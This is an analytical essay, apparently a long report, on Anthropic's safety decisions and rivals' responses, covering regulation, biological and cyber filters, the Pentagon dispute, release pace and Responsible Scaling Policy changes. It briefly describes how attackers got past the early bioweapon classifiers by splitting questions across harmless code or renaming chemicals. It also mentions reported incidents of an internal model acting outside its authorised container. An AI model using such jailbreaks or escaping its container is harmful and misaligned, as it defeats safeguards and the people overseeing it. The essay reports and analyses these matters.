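AI companies also tried to influence who would write the laws. *California's newly signed AI law* cites a New York Times report that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed one of them, Leading the Future, whose first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic put $20 million into Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

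Anthropic's campaigning for regulation drew some imitation, but also organised resistance from its competitors and their investors. Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI seemed to decide few races beyond some local ones.

By early December, Transformer had counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

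The last of these may have been partly influenced by Anthropic, which had let METR's evaluators in that October, and its liability rule resembles the one Anthropic proposed in 2024. But all three go further on state laws than the draft Anthropic was circulating two months earlier. Anthropic's standing in Washington may also be lower than its strategy assumes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's latest proposals, which include limits on the pace of development.

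The White House got agreement from the companies faster than Congress did. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have an official standard to audit against.

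The Accord brought in companies that Anthropic's example had influenced much less. Nvidia's and xAI's safety frameworks were among the thinnest METR had compared, and Meta had refused the European Code. A president's invitation and a summer of security breaches explain why these companies signed better than a wish to match Anthropic does. On that occasion, Anthropic remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin put on his list. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the remark better.

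## Costly safeguards, delayed releases and refused contracts

Turning away customers, holding back a finished model or losing a government contract costs a company far more than signing an accord, so rivals have a reason not to copy these choices. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a testable claim in *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that if Anthropic shows it can constrain itself without taking an economic hit, that could improve safety practices across the industry.

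By that standard, Amodei's list of nine costly decisions is odd evidence. A higher cost makes it more credible that Anthropic meant a decision, but gives rivals less reason to think they could afford to do the same.

### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic's bioweapon filters are separate, smaller AI models that read conversations as they happen. Anthropic writes rules for what to block and what to allow, which it calls a constitution, and then trains the filters on artificial examples of both. In the first version, one filter checked the user's message and a second checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it.

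Anthropic switched these filters on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop people from extracting a long series of steps towards a weapon. The filters were not meant to block every question about chemistry, and the formula for sarin, which anyone can look up, was outside their scope. Anthropic worried most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions.

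In the first version, each filter checked only half of the conversation, so attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless code or get Claude to refer to chemicals by innocent names. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one filter that reads the question and answer together. Paid attackers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the old system, where they found 13 in 695,000.

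That filter cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team looked for savings. In the final design, a very cheap detector reads the model's activations in every conversation and passes only suspicious conversations to a more expensive check. This design cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the single filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put the original system's extra computing at 23.7% and found that it refused a further 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about one in 260. The newer system flags about one in 2,000, and the published ratios imply around 1% extra computing. Anthropic published the method, so a rival can now protect a model with a small fraction of the extra computing that Anthropic first needed, which is close to what Kaplan hoped for.

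Safeguards became still more restrictive with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The company was no longer sure that narrow filters were enough, partly because the model could do more real laboratory science. It therefore redirected almost all biology questions and most chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, such fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of sessions, including those triggered by its filters for hacking and for attempts to copy the model.

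Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, described the over-blocking as a running joke and reported that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, which are presumably valuable markets.

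The filters inconvenienced biologists partly because Anthropic chose to sell the model sooner. Anthropic explained that the alternative to a very broad filter was to delay general release by weeks or months while it built a better one. Releasing the model with the broad filter let the company start earning money from everyone else.

The safeguards may also have stopped serious misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A month earlier, however, the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters.

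OpenAI matched the filters two months after Anthropic launched them. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT Agent with the safeguards that its own framework requires for a model rated "High" for biological and chemical risk. They included a quick check for biology topics, followed by a closer check of anything it caught. Two months is too short for OpenAI to have started from scratch after Anthropic's launch, and its framework already required safeguards at that level. But Anthropic had published its prototype in January 2025, early enough to have influenced OpenAI's design. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models also came with safeguards against dangerous biological and chemical requests, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

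Amodei's remark that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it is compatible with this. A rival can block weapons questions and still advertise that it answers the ordinary biology questions that Fable 5 refused. If so, the companies are competing over how broad the filters should be, and Anthropic moved towards its rivals in August. But Amodei did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens.

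### Holding back Mythos

In February 2026 Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with hacking filters. Glasswing partners received the same underlying model without those filters, as Claude Mythos 5.

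Anthropic says it used the time to build stronger safeguards. In its tests, the new filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, and outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of searching. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

General access then lasted three days. On 12 June the American government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to the Free Press Journal, and restored them around the beginning of July. The government reportedly believed it had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was "relatively simple" and that the same help was already available from public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5,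 according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Anthropic's complaint was probably fair, but it also implies that Anthropic's delay had not kept that kind of help off the market.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security tests suggested the model was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. So Anthropic's main rival was selling a roughly comparable model to everyone about six weeks before Anthropic did.

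OpenAI restricted users' permissions rather than the model itself. The public version refused requests to write a working exploit for a known flaw. Approved users on a middle tier got the code, and the most trusted users got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which ran the attack on a test server in a demonstration described by The Decoder. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May.

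The order of events doesn't show that either OpenAI or Anthropic learned from the other to restrict access to hacking models. Sam Altman dismissed the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos as "fear-based marketing", and Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI restricted a hacking model of its own a month later. But OpenAI had already limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April, according to Claw Times. TechYes reports that OpenAI had staggered the release of earlier cybersecurity models too, and describes Anthropic as the one that "followed a similar playbook". In June, Anthropic offered a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted defenders, an arrangement that closely resembles what OpenAI was already doing in May.

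The government also affected who got these models. TechYes cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access to Mythos, partly for security reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview went only to government-approved organisations. By then, a company that wanted to release a strong hacking model immediately may not have been free to do so, whatever Anthropic had done in February.

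Amodei estimates that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That seems plausible, but Anthropic might not have had the computing capacity for a public release in April anyway. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and even in June Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 off its subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. The delay still cost Anthropic, though perhaps less than four months of sales.

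In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Constantin set this beside Amodei's account of the delay, and it limits what the delay can have achieved. Zhipu, which had no published safety framework at the end of 2025, had almost caught up eight months after Anthropic first had the capability and four months after Anthropic judged its own safeguards ready. The delay gave defenders a useful few months to fix flaws, but Anthropic could not control when attackers would get a comparable tool.

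Anthropic campaigns for export controls on chips sold to China, which gives it a reason to stress the threat from GLM-5.3. "Nearly matches" also refers to only one kind of skill. Even so, if Chinese developers continue to follow this closely, the benefit of a staged release depends mainly on how fast defenders can patch their software.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's rules barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later sought to renegotiate and asked for access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

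The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and on 26 February Anthropic announced that it would not change its position. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was still open to military work. By 4 March it had reopened talks with the Pentagon, and the Washington Post was reporting that Claude was in use in the war against Iran, according to Tech Policy Press.

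Hegseth's first statement would have hurt Anthropic far more than the formal order, which came in a much narrower letter. He first wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted by Built In. Amodei said the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

The contract was small for Anthropic, worth about 2% of the roughly $10 billion a year that Dubach says the company was earning by late 2025. The company also lost an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars from 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., according to Wikiwand's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. The cost of a government campaign against the company is harder to estimate, because a cautious customer may choose another supplier without giving a reason.

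The courts have given Anthropic only a partial remedy. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. In March a federal judge in California suspended one designation and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". That designation was ruled unlawful in August. The Pentagon said in September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

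OpenAI responded almost immediately by signing a Pentagon deal. According to Wikiwand, it "rushed" to sign, and the deal lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought. Altman disputed this, saying the agreement respected the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some OpenAI and Google employees publicly sided with Anthropic.

That reaction from staff is what Amodei's theory predicts, and it may explain why Altman was so keen to claim the same limits. But it didn't stop the deal, and the limits matter only if the contract enforces them. Every other developer could see that refusing the Pentagon had led within days to a ban, a lawsuit and a deal with a more compliant competitor. If Anthropic's conduct sets an example for rivals, its refusal probably taught them to be careful about refusing.

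### Nine decisions against nine complaints

On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to criticism of its leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied two days later with his list of nine decisions, all from roughly the past year. The table lists each decision with its likely cost and what rivals did.

| Amodei's decision | Likely cost to Anthropic | What rivals did |
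|---|---|---|
| Supported SB 53 and other state laws | Political risk when AI regulation was unpopular | OpenAI backed several later state bills |
| Strict biological safeguards | Harmless requests blocked | OpenAI built filters; some rivals sold against Anthropic's |
| Held back Mythos-class models | Part of a lead of several months | OpenAI restricted its cyber versions but released GPT-5.5 to everyone |
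| Kept its limits on military use | A $200 million contract and a federal ban | OpenAI took a Pentagon deal |
| Supported export controls | Conflict with the chipmaker Nvidia | OpenAI is withdrawing its support, according to Mowshowitz |
| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Lost sales | No clear response |
| Published long risk reports and system cards | Staff time and bad publicity | OpenAI publishes similar cards but no regular overall Risk Report |
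| Published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Some political goodwill | No clear response |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The shares | Too recent to judge |

Rivals moved partly towards Anthropic on at most four of the nine decisions, and on two of them OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will accept costs to uphold some of its principles. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial and doesn't think any of the decisions was a "nefarious scheme", but he suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice.

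Most of Calvin's complaints, four in all, concern Anthropic's pace, which the table doesn't cover: its in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research, and its statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these are ordinary business and came before his call to slow the frontier down. He also argued that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the strategy of staying at the frontier.

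If influencing rivals requires computing deals and faster research, that influence has to be large enough to justify them. OpenAI's biological filters support Amodei's case, but its Pentagon deal and early release of GPT-5.5 do not.

Amodei stood by the weakened RSP and the separate compliance framework, but took responsibility for the letter to Congress, the remark about "second place", and the draft bill. Mowshowitz interpreted him as also saying that a company making many decisions should expect some errors.

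The letter was arguably the worst of the three for a company that promotes itself as candid. It is probably the reply Representative Greg Casar received in August after asking about the incidents. Casar (2026) called that reply "insufficient" and wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for, had not fully answered most of his questions, and had not told him how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.

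## ChatGPT and the speed of releases since 2022

Calvin's complaints about pace fit a simpler explanation than Amodei's. On this view, competition over products has set the timetable since 2022, and companies have fitted their safety work into whatever time was left. Frameworks and system cards could still spread, because companies can write them without delaying a launch, but testing time would shrink, because longer testing means a later launch. If Amodei is right that careful companies pull the others up, testing time should at least hold steady as models become more dangerous.

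### The winter of ChatGPT

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, had a working chatbot called Claude, and its staff were arguing about whether to release it. According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), some employees worried that if Claude succeeded, other developers would rush out their own chatbots and might not test them for long. Amodei decided to keep Claude inside the company for more safety tests.

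Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks. The New York Times had earlier reported that some executives feared a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. OpenAI added a chat interface to an older model and released it as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

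Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had mostly kept it from the public. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper reported that Google planned to create a "green lane" to speed up reviews of new AI products and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft launched one in its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

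Bard's first advertisement contained a false claim about a space telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell sharply. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried it before the release had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found the chatbot unready. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

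Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. A few partners, including the software company Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora, had been testing Claude for months.

Google's response is one of the clearest public examples of a race to the bottom, since the company reportedly planned to accept more risk because a competitor had launched. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back probably cost it billions of dollars and did not prevent the race. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a February 2026 podcast he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

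Amodei compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both waited, they would have had more time to test. But OpenAI gained by launching whether or not Anthropic waited, and the two companies had no agreement that could change that.

The 2022 decision to hold Claude back is a poor test of the race to the top, though, because hardly any recruits, customers or journalists knew about it. The people most likely to hear about Claude worked at rival companies, and if Hao and Warzel are right, they took it as a reason to hurry. When outsiders can't verify that a company is holding a model back, they may even think it is preparing a launch.

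Restraint did not ruin Anthropic. The company went public in November 2026, and Singh describes it as worth $1.5 trillion, which supports Amodei's claim that a company can afford to take care. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, an effect Amodei welcomed. The launch he had hoped to avoid therefore probably did more than his restraint to bring AI safety to governments' attention.

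### How fast the models came

The table lists models that each company presented as a new leader in its own lineup. The averages are based on the month each model was first released or, for the early research models, announced.

| Period | Company | Main releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | OpenAI | GPT (Jun 2018), GPT-2 (Feb 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020) | 11.5 months |
| Before 2022 | Google | BERT (Oct 2018), T5 (Oct 2019), LaMDA (May 2021) | 15.5 months |
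| 2023–24 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (Mar 2023), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), o1-preview (Sep 2024) | 6.0 months |
| 2023–24 | Google | PaLM 2 (May 2023), Gemini 1.0 (Dec 2023), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | 6.3 months |
| 2023–24 | Anthropic | Claude (Mar 2023), Claude 2 (Jul 2023), Claude 2.1 (Nov 2023), Claude 3 (Mar 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 3.8 months |
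| 2025 to June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec), GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (Apr) | 2.3 months |
| 2025 to June 2026 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 5.5 months |
| 2025 to June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep), Opus 4.5 (Nov), Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026), Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (spring), Fable 5 (Jun) | 2.0 months |

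OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from almost a year to about ten weeks. Google's fell a good deal after ChatGPT and has changed little since. Anthropic had the shortest gap in both periods in which it sold models, so although it held Claude back in 2022, it has not released later models more slowly than its rivals. The main exception is its four-month delay of the first Mythos models.

These averages exaggerate the change, because companies decide for themselves when to give a model a new number, and GPT-5.1 was a much smaller step from GPT-5 than GPT-3 was from GPT-2. The gap between OpenAI's whole-number versions shrank only slightly, from 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models from before 2022 were also research projects that companies published for specialists rather than sold as products. A two-month gap between releases does not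 mean two months of testing, since companies work on several models at once.

The dates of individual launches are better evidence of competition than the averages. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 did well, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months and that the code red was not the reason for the release date. The first claim is probably true, but the second is less convincing.

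### The time left for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The company said it had spent six of those months making the model safer. No other major release seems to have had a publicly documented testing period that long until Anthropic delayed Mythos.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet the May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

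In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days to test models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

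Most of the newspapers' sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But METR made a similar complaint about o3 under its own name that same month, so the reports are hard to dismiss. OpenAI's defence is also partly right, because a company that has already built an automated biology test can run it on a new model in hours, and a model that differs little from the last one needs fewer new tests.

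Automated testing helps least with the kind of danger the GPT-4 tester described, which people find only after working with a model for weeks. With automation, testing has also adapted to the release schedule. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it presented its automated tests partly as a way to keep up with more frequent improvements in its models. The revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI depart from its own commitments under some conditions.

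The trend has not gone only one way. METR got better terms for GPT-5 than for o3, and later had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Ten business days is more than "days" suggests, but it is still very short for models that can do far more damage than GPT-4 could. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has moved back towards routinely taking seven months.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

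Before Anthropic was a leading developer, some people in the AI safety community believed it had promised not to push the frontier forward. They now disagree about whether it made that promise.

The closest public text to a commitment is Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. In it, the company said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to continue this way, but the essay only described what the company had done and why, and made no promise about later models.

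In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable public system at the time. Several people then said Anthropic staff had assured them the company would not release the most capable system. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and one of Anthropic's first investors, reportedly believed this was explicit policy. Some employees replied that staying behind competitors had been a strategic priority for a time but never a commitment. One who joined in 2023 said they had barely heard of the idea before Claude 3 came out.

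Most likely, some people at Anthropic gave this assurance in private and meant it, but the company never adopted it as a rule. Anthropic still benefited from the misunderstanding, because such an assurance would have helped it recruit and raise money among people who feared an AI race. It does not seem to have corrected them until it had a model that led the field. Some critics recall employees telling them to hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, as the firmer commitment.

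### How fast Anthropic now moves

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks usefulness in messier work.

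The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

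Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her starting point is that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If c is the growth rate of computing power and s that of software efficiency, then total progress grows at c + s. To double the total while c stays the same, software has to improve at a new rate s′:

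$$s' = 2(c+s) - c = 2s + c, \qquad \frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If software supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress, it must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because new ideas get harder to find, she raises her guess to roughly 10 times. Anthropic employees informally report about 12 times.

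The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks. People judge their own productivity badly, and METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on her starting figure. If the real acceleration is 1.3, at METR's low end, her steps up to the last adjustment imply that researchers work only about 2 to 2.5 times as fast. Even that would be a large change in how quickly a frontier developer can work.

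METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have provided unusually useful evidence, because Amodei's case for staying at the frontier depends on the company using its position for safety, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety work has shared proportionally in the speed-up.

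Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers, which is consistent with the 2023 essay. The company still seems to want to avoid spreading techniques that speed up the field, but it no longer seems to think that this requires it to go slowly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that building AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

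### Whether the race needed Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders say the race would have happened without it, and the events of 2022 mostly support them. Google had an unreleased chatbot. Meta put a scientific language model called Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it after three days of criticism. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot by the end of 2023. One of Anthropic's early investors similarly argues that the founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, although he accepts that it is fair to criticise people who fear AI for investing in it.

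Critics answer that the founders had helped start the race before they left OpenAI. Amodei worked on the research showing that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. That research gave other developers a reason to build larger models. Without them, the industry would probably have made the same discovery within a few years, though the timing is hard to know.

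If Anthropic closed tomorrow, two large companies would still be racing, and Altman's alarm in December 2025 was about Google. But Anthropic adds to the pressure now, because a third competitor with the shortest release gaps gives the other two less room to slow down. Its rivals can also use its argument, since OpenAI has as much reason as Anthropic to believe that it will lose if it waits.

The defence also limits how much influence Amodei can claim for Anthropic. If rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, its conduct has little effect on pace, which determines how long a company has to test a model before selling it. Anthropic could still influence what companies publish and which filters they install, but its careful example would do little to give testers more time.

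## Why promises to pause development were withdrawn

A pause commitment is the only part of a safety framework that could have given testers more time, because it halts development until safeguards are ready. Anthropic's RSP implied such a commitment from September 2023. Anthropic widened the exceptions to it, then dropped it on 24 February 2026. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also made some of their commitments depend on what competitors did.

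### From an emergency exception to an escape clause

Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional from the start. In its first RSP, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have fitted that description.

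In a footnote to the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that ARC Evals had proposed something similar in 2023, but wanted a company to exhaust its other options first. Most developers had no published framework in October 2024, so it was plausible that the condition would be met.

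Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A reader who skipped the footnotes would have thought this promise much firmer than it was.

The table lists the changes in each version that bear most on what Anthropic had promised.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
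|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Implied pause if safeguards are late, with an emergency exception |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broader escape clause; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Implied pause dropped; stronger safeguards become industry-wide recommendations; Risk Reports and matching commitments added |
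| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold requires overall progress to speed up; only some staff get full Risk Reports |

Version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Anthropic switched on its Level 3 safeguards. The company argued that the weapons threat came from many people getting unguarded access to a model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by the few employees capable of it. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about whether Level 3 was supposed to stop theft by Anthropic's own technical experts, a goal he thought unrealistic in the time available. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic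 narrowed a standard just as it had to meet it, and outsiders had hoped a pause commitment would prevent that.

Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November 2026.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic split the policy into two lists. One contains what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, chiefly keeping the Level 3 protections it already had. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic writes of these recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

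Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It gave up promises about future, more dangerous models, the ones for which a pause would have mattered.

They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from a high standard and could lower it if competitors were lax. Now it begins from a lower standard and goes higher only if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what competitors do, but they lead to different results when nobody knows how good competitors' safeguards are. In that case, the old policy held Anthropic to the higher standard, and the new one does not.

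An appendix sets out three commitments related to competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it loses its lead.
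- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their standard, and delay if it has to.

The third commitment applies to any safeguard. If a competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments leave a gap. If several companies are close to the threshold and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. This is probably the most dangerous of the possible situations, and it looks a lot like the one Anthropic describes when explaining why it changed the policy.

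If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must still compare its safeguards with its competitors' in a Risk Report and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments do not cover.

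### Anthropic's reasons

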